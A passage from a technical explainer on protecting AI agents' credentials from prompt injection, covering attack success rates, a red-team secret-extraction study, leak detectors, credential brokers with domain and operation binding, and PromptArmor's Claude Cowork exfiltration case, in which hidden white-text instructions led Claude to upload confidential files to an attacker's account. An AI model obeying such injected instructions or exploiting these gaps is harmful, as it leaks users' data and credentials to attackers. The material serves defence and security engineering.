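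Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. The test set had changed, so these percentages depend on the attacks tested as well as the model. The choice of model still makes a large difference. On the September benchmark, the lowest rate after 15 attempts among models from other companies than Anthropic was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The rate also varies by task. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use.

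The best evidence for relying on the model comes from browser tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is much better than earlier results, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers can also look for cases the testers did not think of.

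#### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, this is about 10% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000.

The measured rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts because some situations are much easier to attack than others. For Opus 5, Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool trained against earlier models to attack 40 coding scenarios. It made 200 attempts per scenario, and 0.56% of them succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, at least one would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. Detectors that scan what the agent reads for injected instructions reduced the 13 to four. An attacker who finds a weak scenario may be able to use it again.

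Attackers can also target many victims. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, one agent would obey it on average, and one disclosed credential may be all the attacker needs.

Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and make hundreds of attempts. Real attackers usually do not know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may get them detected. The attack success rates in these tests are therefore probably higher than a typical user would face. But they are averages over many kinds of harmful action, and no one has published a comparable rate for a rule like Moltbook's.

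### Testing rules against a persistent attacker

Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, tested written rules about credentials. They built a chatbot on Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned off the model's safety filters and put three secrets in its standing instructions: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second copy of Gemini attacked the chatbot through the chat, so this was a test of direct injection. In each round, the attacker sent ten messages, kept the five that worked best and rewrote them for the next round. It also tried new approaches from a library of more than 40.

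The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 for each secret, 0.1 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from its instructions. They counted 0.9, the score for all three secrets, as a critical leak. Without any defence, the chatbot revealed everything within 25 rounds. The other set-ups ran until they reached 0.9 or completed 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
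|---|---|
| Filters on the user's messages | 39 |
| Written rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Labels giving the standing instructions priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on the chatbot's replies | None in 500 |
| All of the above | None in 500 |
| All except the reply filter | None in 500 |

The written rules lasted almost 500 messages. None of these defences had a critical leak in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much stronger than they were. In the longer runs, the leak score typically stayed near zero and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so a defender watching for gradually worsening leaks would have had little warning.

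Each defence that relied on the model eventually broke when used alone, but the combination in the last row did not, although Deep and colleagues conclude that every such defence broke. Of 5,000 attacks on the combination, 23 extracted something, and the highest score was 0.1. A single secret scores 0.3, so none of those replies contained a complete secret in readable form. Several weak defences together held up far better than any one of them, though a longer campaign might have broken them too.

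The reply filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring looked for the same kind of match. The filter blocked any reply that contained text from the standing instructions, so a secret spelled out letter by letter or converted into a code could have passed it without being counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

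They also attacked three models with their normal safety settings but no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one reply. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker attacker.

### Watching for leaks inside the model

A filter that reads only the output can miss a disguised secret. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, looked for signs of theft before the model produced any text. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, after the model had processed both the credentials and the request. They measured how far these activations were from those for 500 harmless prompts and trained a small classifier to recognise attempts to obtain a credential.

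On Qwen 2.5 7B, the small model from the eBay experiment, the classifier scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of attacks from harmless prompts and 0.5 means guessing. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. Searching the output for credentials scored 0.73. The classifier stayed accurate when attackers asked for the secret in encodings it had not seen in training, because it did not depend on what the output looked like. It caught 88% of the attacks in a broader mix.

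The second method uses decoys, which are fake credentials that no legitimate task needs, so if one appears in the output, something has gone wrong. Suppose the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker picks one at random. The chance of detection is *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β), where β is the chance of missing a leaked decoy. With one real credential, four decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detection is about 79%. It falls towards zero if the attacker can tell which credential is real, for example because the instructions name the one that works.

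The third method adds up small leaks over a conversation to catch an attacker who extracts a key one character at a time. A separate model estimates how much each reply reveals, and the system intervenes when the total reaches a limit. In 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, the method caught 90% of the thefts, at turn nine on average, without blocking any harmless conversation. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, caught 12%. The estimate for a single turn cannot exceed about 4.1 bits, and the limit was 10 bits, so this method alone would miss a whole key leaked in one reply.

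Together, the three methods caught 94% of single-turn attacks and raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless prompts. Detection fell to 71% without access to activations, which companies that offer models only as an online service do not provide. Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary. They also identify a "severe structural blind spot" in the prototype, which doesn't cover credentials in the arguments of tool calls. An agent that uses curl to send its Moltbook key to an attacker would put the key in one of those arguments.

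## Binding a credential to the domains where it may be used

Moltbook's rule that an agent may send its key only to Moltbook becomes much stronger when software outside the model enforces it. This requires keeping the real key from the agent, which could otherwise send it anywhere its network connection reaches. A credential broker holds the key instead and adds it to a request after the request has left the agent's environment, but only if the request is going to an approved host (a named machine or service, such as api.github.com).

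The exact rule is short. For each credential *s*, whoever configures the broker lists a set of allowed hosts, *D*(*s*). If *h* is the host that the broker will actually contact to deliver a request, then

the broker attaches *s* to the request only if *h* ∈ *D*(*s*).

Nothing else about the request can make up for a host outside *D*(*s*), however convincing the agent's reason for contacting it.

Password managers have long applied a similar rule for people. The program saves each password with its site's address and offers to fill it in only there. A phishing page that copies a bank's design may fool the customer, but its address is different, so the password manager does not offer the password. The customer can still copy the password out and paste it into the page by hand, but a broker gives the agent no command for doing that.

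### One request, step by step

*Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, by Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, follows a request through the company's open-source broker, Agent Vault. The agent has a harmless placeholder string instead of the credential.

1. The agent writes a request to api.github.com and puts `__github_token__` where the real token would go.
2. A setting in the agent's environment sends the request to the broker instead of GitHub.
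3. The broker identifies the agent, looks for a rule that covers api.github.com and, if it finds one, decrypts the real token in its own memory.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the token.
5. The broker forwards the request to GitHub, which sees an ordinary authenticated request.
6. GitHub's response returns to the agent through the broker.

Encryption normally prevents a program in the middle from reading or changing a web request. To get around this, the broker runs its own certificate authority, which issues the kind of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Infisical explains that the operator sets the agent's machine to trust this authority. The agent's software then accepts the broker in GitHub's place, and the broker decrypts the request, changes it and sends it to the real GitHub over a second encrypted connection.

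The broker has to apply the host check to that second connection. A request can name one host in its headers while the connection goes to another, and an attacker who controls the agent can choose both. If the broker checked only the header, a request labelled "api.github.com" could send the token to the attacker's server. The broker should check the name it is about to connect to and confirm that the server has a valid certificate for that name. An unencrypted connection has no certificate to check, and OpenAI supplies vault secrets only to HTTPS destinations.

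#### Redirects

A server can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the client to try another address. Suppose an allowed host redirects the agent to attacker.example. If the broker passes the redirect back, the agent's software makes a new request containing the placeholder, and the broker checks the new host as usual.

A broker that follows redirects itself is riskier, because its request already contains the real token. If it resends that request to an attacker's address, the attacker gets the token even though the first host passed the check. The broker must treat each hop as a separate request. For a chain of hosts *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₖ, it may attach *s* at hop *i* only if *h*ᵢ ∈ *D*(*s*).

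### A worked example

Suppose a developer's agent uses GitHub and Notion, a service for notes and documents. The broker holds a credential for each, with these bindings:

*D*(GitHub token) = {api.github.com}

*D*(Notion key) = {api.notion.com}

The attacker runs attacker.example, and the network lets the agent connect to any site. Injected text could make the agent try any of the six pairings.

| Placeholder in the request | Host contacted | What the broker sends | Outcome |
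|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | api.github.com | The real GitHub token | GitHub accepts it |
| GitHub token | api.notion.com | The placeholder | Notion rejects it |
| GitHub token | attacker.example | The placeholder | The attacker gets a useless string |
| Notion key | api.github.com | The placeholder | GitHub rejects it |
| Notion key | api.notion.com | The real Notion key | Notion accepts it |
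| Notion key | attacker.example | The placeholder | The attacker gets a useless string |

If the agent puts both placeholders in one request to GitHub, the broker replaces only the GitHub one. The table follows the design in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, which leaves a placeholder unchanged when the request goes to an unlisted host. A broker could instead block such a request, which would protect the credential equally well.

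### What injected text can and cannot change

Injected text can influence everything the model writes, including the host, headers and body of a request. *D*(*s*) is a setting in the broker, so nothing in a request can change it, provided the agent cannot edit the broker's settings. If a post saying that Moltbook has moved to a new domain leads the agent to send a request there, the broker will not attach the key.

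Under domain binding, no request to attacker.example carries the key, even if the model obeys every injected instruction and however many times the attacker tries. A written rule, by contrast, becomes more likely to fail as attempts add up. The remaining risks are errors in the broker or the list of allowed domains, and attacks that go through an allowed host.

A stolen placeholder is useless on its own because only the broker connects it to a credential. If an attacker sends `__github_token__` to GitHub from another computer, GitHub rejects it like any other wrong password. An attacker who can send requests through the broker could use the placeholder, so Infisical recommends making the broker reachable only from the agent's private network.

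The agent may still hold a credential of its own, such as one that identifies it to the broker. OpenAI describes one arrangement in which a restricted key stays readable inside the sandbox but can only connect environments to OpenAI's service, so someone who steals it cannot use it to log in to GitHub.

Domain binding covers only the copies of a credential that the broker controls. If the developer also leaves the real GitHub token in a `.env` file, the agent can read it and send it out as ordinary text, and the broker has no placeholder to check.

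#### Secrets in the response or the body

A broker can keep a credential out of the request an agent writes but still expose it in the response. In a demonstration in Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works*, Claude Code sends a placeholder to Postman Echo, a service that returns whatever it receives. Because the operator has listed Postman Echo as an allowed destination, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real credential, and the service sends that credential back to Claude Code. Infisical presents this as proof that the substitution works, but the reply contradicts its claim that "the only thing that ever lived in Claude was the placeholder". A host that repeats request headers should not be in *D*(*s*) for any valuable credential.

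Few services repeat a credential like this, but many issue new ones. For example, a login service may return a session token when a program sends it a long-lived secret. Anthropic warns that its vault does not hide such tokens, because the vault changes only outgoing requests. Anthropic advises developers to exchange the secret themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

The position of the placeholder in the request also matters. Suppose injected text gets the agent to post a public GitHub comment containing the placeholder. If the broker replaces placeholders in request bodies, it will publish the real token, and the host check will pass because the comment goes to GitHub. Anthropic lets developers limit substitution to headers, where most services expect a key, but by default the vault substitutes in both headers and bodies.

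### Allowlists, audience limits and DPoP

Domain binding is separate from an egress allowlist, although both use lists of hosts. The allowlist limits where the agent can connect, while *D*(*s*) limits where a particular credential can be sent. In OpenAI's vault system, `allowed_domains` is the allowlist, and each credential has its own `allowed_hosts`. When the developer restricts the network, the allowlist must include every host that any credential needs.

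In the worked example, an allowlist of api.github.com and api.notion.com would block attacker.example. But if the agent had the real credentials, the allowlist would let it send the GitHub token to Notion, perhaps into a page that the attacker can read. Domain binding prevents that, but it does not stop the agent from sending the developer's private files to attacker.example, because those files are not credentials. OpenAI's newer hosted sandboxes allow all outbound connections by default, so a developer who adds a bound credential without changing the network setting has protected only the credential.

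An audience-limited token specifies the server it is for, and other servers should reject it. This prevents a dishonest or compromised server from taking a token it has received and using it elsewhere, which matters when several services accept tokens from one company login system. The limit does not stop a thief from using the token at the specified server.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) limits who can use a token. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a proposed broker design, describes how it would work for agents. The agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the broker, which ties the token to that public key. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the service checks both the token and the signature. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce the signature, but could do so if injected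 instructions also got the agent to send the private key.

DPoP also needs the service's cooperation. Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, points out that the issuer must tie the token to a key and the service must check the proof each time the token is used. GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most login tokens for online business software have no such check. A broker can add domain binding to these credentials without any change to the service.

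The table compares what each measure does on its own. In the columns other than domain binding, the agent holds the real credential.

| Attack | Domain binding | Egress allowlist | Audience limit | DPoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a credential to an unlisted attacker's site | Only the placeholder leaves | Blocked | The thief can use it at its intended server | Useless without the private key |
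| The agent sends its GitHub token to Notion, which is also listed | Only the placeholder leaves | Not stopped | A thief can use it at GitHub | Useless without the private key |
| A server that properly received a credential tries it at another service | Not stopped | Not stopped | Rejected | Useless without the private key |
| The agent sends private files to an unlisted attacker's site | Not stopped | Blocked | Not stopped | Not stopped |
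| The agent takes an unauthorised action at a permitted service | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The measures work well together because an allowlist covers the files that domain binding does not, and an audience limit or DPoP reduces the damage if a credential leaks from the broker or an allowed service.

### Designs in use

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer domain binding for agents that run on their servers. Infisical also names Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as companies that add credentials outside the agent's sandbox. OpenClaw, the program many Moltbook agents ran on, has a similar feature, but its *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes the proxy as off by default.

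#### OpenAI

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes the hosted containers in which OpenAI's models can run commands. A proxy beside the container handles all outgoing traffic, enforces an allowlist and inserts secrets for approved destinations. According to OpenAI's *Shell*, developers specify each secret's domain, name and value in the `domain_secrets` setting. The model and the container receive only a name such as `$API_KEY`. The containers have no network access until an administrator approves a list of domains and the developer enables access in the request. OpenAI still documented the feature in November 2026.

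OpenAI has since added vaults to its Agents API, a service for running agents that was in public beta in October. Developers store a credential in a vault, and the sandbox receives a placeholder in an environment variable. Developers must list the exact host names where the credential may be used, so permission for example.com does not extend to its subdomains. To change the list later, they have to create a new credential.

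OpenAI warns that deleting a secret from the vault neither revokes the token at the service that issued it nor stops a running session. A replacement secret takes effect only in a new session. After a suspected leak, the developer therefore has to revoke the old token at the issuing service, such as GitHub, and update the vault.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why credentials were moved out of the sandbox in Managed Agents, its service for running long tasks. In the original design, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but that would have required guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token.

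Anthropic now handles credentials differently for different tools. For the many tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services, Claude calls a proxy that fetches the credential from a vault and contacts the service. For Git, the system uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox, then adds the token to the local Git configuration. The company says the agent never handles the token, but does not explain what prevents code in the sandbox from reading that configuration.

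Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced placeholders for command-line tools, which were still in beta in November 2026. Anthropic's *Credentials* explains that a developer can list up to 16 hosts for each credential. An entry such as `*.example.com` covers every subdomain of example.com but not example.com itself. Such entries need care because some hosting companies let customers create their own subdomains, and an attacker could create one that the entry covers. The same pattern can also cover different subdomains in different products. In an older Infisical product, `*.github.com` covers api.github.com but not a.b.github.com.

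Developers can also choose an "unrestricted" setting, which lets the vault insert the secret into requests to any host the network allows. If the network is unrestricted too, injected text can get the agent to send a request containing the placeholder to attacker.example, and the proxy will replace the placeholder with the real key, even though the agent never sees the key itself.

Placeholders do not work for services whose clients use the secret to compute a signature instead of sending it, because a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses such signatures, so placeholders would not have worked for the AWS credentials that Claude sent out in Anthropic's phishing exercise. For signed requests, OpenAI recommends keeping the credential in the developer's application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation.

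#### Agent Vault

Agent Vault can serve agents from any company. The operator creates a "service" for each destination, consisting of a host and instructions for authenticating to it. The agent never has the credential. The broker can put it in the request's header, web address or body, and it records each request, including which agent made it and which credential the broker used.

The setting that directs traffic to the broker is in the agent's environment, so code running there could ignore it and connect to GitHub directly. Such a request would carry only the placeholder, so the credential would stay safe, but the broker would not log the request. Hartman recommends having the network block direct connections to any service the broker covers.

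Infisical recommends running the broker on a separate machine from the agent, but close enough that hundreds of requests in a row do not become slow. When Agent Vault runs on the same computer as the agent, as in Infisical's demonstration, nothing isolates the credentials from an agent that can run commands there. Separate containers on one machine are better, but they share the operating system's kernel, and Infisical warns that a single kernel flaw could expose the broker's secrets.

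After Agent Vault, Infisical introduced Agent Proxy, a broker that fetches secrets from Infisical's main store instead of storing them itself. Infisical now tells users to choose Agent Vault for every new setup and plans to remove the "proxied services" that Agent Proxy setups depend on.

#### Credential Broker for Agents

Hartman, of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published the CB4A proposal as an internet draft on 29 March 2026, with an expiry date of 30 September 2026. Anyone can submit an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and submitting a draft does not make it a standard.

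Hartman describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access:

| Method | What the agent holds | Hartman's view |
|---|---|---|
| The broker adds the real credential to each request | No real credential | Strongest isolation, but slower, and everything stops if the broker fails |
| The broker obtains a short-lived, limited token and gives it to the agent | A real token for seconds or minutes | Recommended where the service offers such tokens |
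| The broker gives the agent the long-lived credential and revokes it afterwards | The real credential | Weakest, for old services with no alternative |

Only the first method allows domain binding as defined here. Under the second, the agent holds a working token, so injected text can make the agent send the token anywhere the network permits. Hartman relies on short lifetimes and DPoP to make a stolen token useless.

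Posta argues that Hartman's preference is backward for most companies today, because so few services check DPoP proofs. Even a token that lasts only a minute gives a usable secret to an agent that isn't trusted with secrets. Posta's company sells a broker of the first kind, but the argument holds for any service that accepts a token without checking who sent it. If a service does check, Hartman's preferred method avoids sending all traffic through the broker.

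CB4A also separates the program that approves requests from the one that handles credentials, so an attacker who takes over the approving program does not get the credentials. The agent must submit a form naming the service, the action and the reason. The broker keeps the reason for later investigations but must not use it to decide whether to approve the request, so an attacker cannot win approval by getting the agent to write a persuasive explanation.

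Both writers worry about concentrating so many credentials in one place. Hartman rates a takeover of the broker as a critical threat and cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that holds companies' keys for different AI providers and sends requests to them. Attackers put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM's packages, and Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign affected about 500,000 corporate identities. The incident is a reason to keep credentials away from agents, but it is equally a reason to be wary of brokers, since LiteLLM sat between its users and the services they called.

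### A test of one broker

Most of the evidence that these products work comes from their makers' descriptions. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker directly in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, but the broker, Corvic Security Vault, is made by their employer, Corvic AI. The vault stores each credential and its intended host in a "connector", and the agent's code receives only the connector's name.

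On 27 September 2026, the team ran two experiments from inside the sandbox where agents' code runs. One used a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the other used a connector for GitHub. The team wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand. They also included controls, because a sandbox with no network connection would pass every test for leaks. A request to GitHub therefore had to succeed, and requests to unrelated sites had to arrive without a credential.

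| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Request the user's account details from GitHub without supplying a token | GitHub returned the details |
| Inspect the GitHub request before it left the program | No authentication header |
| Search 20 environment variables and the file that lists them | No credential found |
| Search 12 common credential locations and folders for mounted secrets | Nothing there |
| Send requests to three services that return what they receive | No credential in the replies |
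| Request a list of models from OpenAI | OpenAI rejected it for lack of authentication |
| Ask the Amazon and Google metadata services for cloud credentials | No reply within six seconds |

The team scored 16 probes in seven categories, and all 16 passed. The GitHub experiment gives the clearest support for domain binding. The vault logged in to GitHub, but the echo services and OpenAI received no credential from the same sandbox.

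The FRED connector failed because FRED expects its key in the web address, but someone had configured the vault to put it in a header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues use the failure to show that storing a credential safely does not ensure that the broker uses it correctly. The total remained 16 out of 16 because they scored security separately from whether a connector worked. But the FRED experiment had no successful login to serve as a control, as the GitHub one did. Its clean replies from echo services are weaker evidence, because nothing confirmed that the vault could attach the key to any request.

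The researchers used scripts rather than a model under attack, which is reasonable for testing a host check because the check should return the same result whoever wrote the request. But 16 chosen probes cannot show how well the vault would resist someone looking for a flaw. The search for credentials also relied on familiar formats, so it could have missed a credential in an unusual format.

Kenney and colleagues say they did not test redirect chains or DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes which machine a domain name points to between lookups. Either could defeat a broker that checks the wrong host or checks only once. They also did not test browser tools, token capture during renewal, the state that MCP connections keep between requests, or what happens when an attacker takes over an allowed host. They did not verify the vault's encryption, its separation of customers or its audit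 logs.

The paper also scores eight threats before and after the vault is in place. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into the prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Agent sends a credential to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Agent's code finds a credential in its environment | 20 | 4 |
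| Connector has excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Credential leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Connector is misconfigured | 9 | 6 |

The product's makers based these scores on expert judgement, not measurement. They lowered the score for pasted secrets from 25 to 4 on the assumption that people stop pasting them. The vault alone cannot ensure this, and the team separately recommends software that detects and blocks credentials in chat messages. The highest remaining score is for excessive permissions, because the vault does not change what a token allows. If the GitHub token can delete repositories, the vault will attach it to a request to delete one.

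## Misuse inside the allowed domains and narrower bindings

Deleting repositories is only one way to misuse the over-privileged token that Kenney and colleagues warned about. Injected text could also get the agent to make a private repository public or copy private code into a public one. These requests all go to api.github.com, so they pass the host check. To block them, the broker needs a rule about what the agent may do at the host, which is harder to write than a list of domains.

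Domain binding also has gaps that are easier to fix. Some arise because a host name does not always identify who receives a request, and others because a secret can leak after the broker has correctly checked the host.

### Shared domains and wildcards

Data sent to a host that belongs to one company reaches only that company, but anyone can open an account at GitHub, Google Docs or npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), from PromptArmor, which sells security monitoring for AI products, explains that injected text can get an agent to upload private data to a public GitHub repository or publish it in an npm package that the attacker can download. Google Docs also hosts Google Forms, where a web address can contain a form's answers, so an agent can send data to an attacker's form just by requesting a page.

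PromptArmor recommends that developers check, before allowing a domain, whether an attacker could have a page or account there and whether the site accepts uploads made with an attacker's key. If so, the developer can leave the domain out or permit only the requests the task needs. For example, an agent that installs npm packages needs to download them but doesn't need to publish any.

Wildcards are especially risky at large cloud companies, where any customer can create a matching address. A developer whose agent needs one storage bucket at Amazon might add `*.amazonaws.com` to the egress allowlist, which would also let the agent upload files to an attacker's bucket. A wildcard in a credential's binding can expose the credential itself. Microsoft Azure customers can name a rented machine under `cloudapp.azure.com`, so a binding to `*.cloudapp.azure.com` lets the broker deliver the real credential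 to an attacker's machine.

fnox's *Credential proxy* describes a broker that runs on the developer's own computer. In its rules, an asterisk stands for exactly one part of a host name, and fnox rejects patterns as broad as `*.com`. A pattern such as `*.s3.amazonaws.com` would still cover other customers' buckets, so fnox recommends wildcards only for domains that the developer controls or fully trusts. Listing exact hosts avoids the problem.

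### The Claude Cowork case

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user shares and connect only to listed domains. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The list included api.anthropic.com because Cowork needs Anthropic's service to work.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, PromptArmor demonstrated an attack through that domain. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes these steps:

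1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a Word document that poses as a skill. It contains hidden instructions in tiny white text.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill, so Claude reads the document.
4. Claude follows the instructions and sends the largest available file to Anthropic's file-upload service, using an API key from the document.
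5. The network proxy sees that the request is going to api.anthropic.com and lets it through. The key belongs to the attacker, so the file arrives in the attacker's account.

The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the file, which contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork did not prompt the user to approve any step. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but in another test Opus 4.5 sent out customer records the same way. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) called the method a "creative workaround" for the limit on domains.

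Anthropic already knew about the gap, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found in October 2025 in the tool that runs code for Claude's chat service. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reports that one upload could carry up to 30 MB. Claude refused many versions of the injected text before one worked reliably. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. According to PromptArmor, the gap was still open when Cowork came out.

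Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because an attacker can use every function available at a listed domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing api.anthropic.com also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects a request with the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Rehberger had similarly proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

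The attacker stole files but never obtained the user's credential. Domain binding would not have prevented the theft, because it limits where the user's credential can go, and this request used the attacker's credential. Like Cowork's proxy, a broker that checks only the host treats any request to an approved host as safe, but a host name does not identify an account. A token bound to api.github.com can likewise write to a repository that the attacker reads.

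Anthropic's repair is the converse of domain binding. Domain binding lists the permitted hosts for each credential, while the repair lists the permitted credentials for a host. If *C*(*h*) is the set of credentials that the agent may use at host *h*, then

the proxy forwards a request to *h* only if the request's credential is in *C*(*h*).

With both rules in force, the agent cannot send the user's credential to an unlisted host or use a stranger's credential at a listed one, but it can still use the user's own credential to share a document with the attacker.

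### Redirects, returned secrets and unmanaged credentials

Besides rechecking the host at each redirect, a broker has to guard against DNS rebinding, in which a name starts to point to a different machine after the check. fnox does this by checking every address the name resolves to and connecting only to those addresses. By default, it also refuses private addresses, including those of cloud metadata services.

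A broker cannot monitor what a permitted service does with a request after receiving it. Some services forward requests to other companies, and OpenAI advises caution about allowing such services. A developer should know where a service like this sends requests before binding a valuable credential to it.

A permitted service can also return the credential to the agent, as Postman Echo did in Infisical's demonstration. In a similar example in OpenAI's guide, the developer binds a dummy secret to httpbin.org and asks the model to report the headers the site returns. OpenAI states that raw secrets do not appear in the model's context, but for a site that repeats headers, this would require filtering the response, which the guide does not mention.

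Some brokers filter responses, replacing any returned secret with its placeholder. *Credential proxy*, the documentation for Varlock, another local broker, explains why this is unreliable. Varlock's filter looks only for exact copies of the secret in small, uncompressed text responses. It misses secrets that the service has shortened or re-encoded, and the agent's program can bypass it by requesting a compressed response. Varlock therefore advises binding a secret only to hosts that the developer trusts not to return it.

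Some credentials also bypass the broker. Docker's agent sandboxes have an optional setting that sends the real token from an OAuth login into the sandbox. Docker's proxy also leaves in place any credential that the agent's own program adds to an unencrypted request. To keep an agent on the same computer from reading the original secrets, fnox offers a sandbox that hides common credential folders and blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. A credential in an unusual folder stays readable unless the developer adds that folder to the hidden list.

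### Binding a credential to operations

Operation binding is scope binding that also fixes the permitted action and its details, such as the account, recipient or amount. For each credential *s*, the operator defines a set *P*(*s*) of permitted combinations. If a request goes to host *h*, asks for operation *o* and has details *v*, then

the broker attaches *s* only if (*h*, *o*, *v*) ∈ *P*(*s*).

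Domain binding is the special case in which *P*(*s*) accepts every operation and every detail at the listed hosts.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example wants an agent to fix a bug in an open-source project whose repository is called example/parser. The agent needs to read this repository and save its changes on a branch, a separate line of work that maintainers can review before adding it to the main version. A suitable binding would permit read requests for example/parser and write requests only for its fix-bug branch, even though the token covers all of the developer's repositories.

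| What injected text asks the agent to do | Domain binding | Operation binding |
|---|---|---|
| Send the token to attacker.example | Refused | Refused |
| Read a private repository | Allowed | Refused |
| Copy code into a new public repository | Allowed | Refused |
| Change the main branch of example/parser | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete example/parser | Allowed | Refused |
| Put a security flaw in the bug fix on fix-bug | Allowed | Allowed |
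| Copy a private file from the computer to fix-bug | Allowed | Allowed |

The last two attacks succeed because the binding does not cover the content of the changes. A maintainer might notice the security flaw during review, but by then the private file would already be exposed, because the branch is public as soon as the agent writes to it.

fnox's documentation gives a working rule of this kind. The broker inserts a GitHub token only into the authorization header of requests to api.github.com, only for the methods GET, POST and PATCH, and only for paths that begin with `/repos/example/`. In web requests, GET normally reads something, while POST and PATCH create or change it. The rule leaves out DELETE, so the agent cannot use it to delete a repository. It covers all of the repositories owned by "example", though the developer could narrow the path to one.

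A rule about methods and paths cannot always restrict an agent to one branch, because some GitHub requests specify the branch in the body, which the broker would also have to read. Services that use GraphQL have the same problem, because in this query language a harmless request and a destructive one can have the same method and path. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a sandbox whose proxy can read GraphQL requests and apply rules to their operations. Unless the developer specifies a protocol such as GraphQL, the proxy accepts any method and path at an allowed host.

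The broker and the service must also interpret paths the same way. The broker may treat an encoded slash as part of a name, while the service decodes it and reaches a different location. fnox refuses encoded slashes in any request covered by a path rule, so some legitimate requests to GitLab, another code-hosting service, need a broader rule.

The service can enforce part of the binding itself. fnox can request a token from GitLab that works for one project and lasts an hour, and then let the agent use it only to comment on proposed changes. If that rule has a mistake, the token still cannot reach other projects. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that gives the agent permission for a narrow action instead of a key. The broker restricts the form of web requests and runs commands on remote machines itself.

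### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Many agents act through tools that a developer has written, such as one that issues refunds. An agent may have permission to use this tool but not to refund a particular amount to a particular account, so permission for a call is separate from permission to use the tool. If the program checks only the tool's name and the format of the arguments, it will accept an attacker's account number just as it would a customer's.

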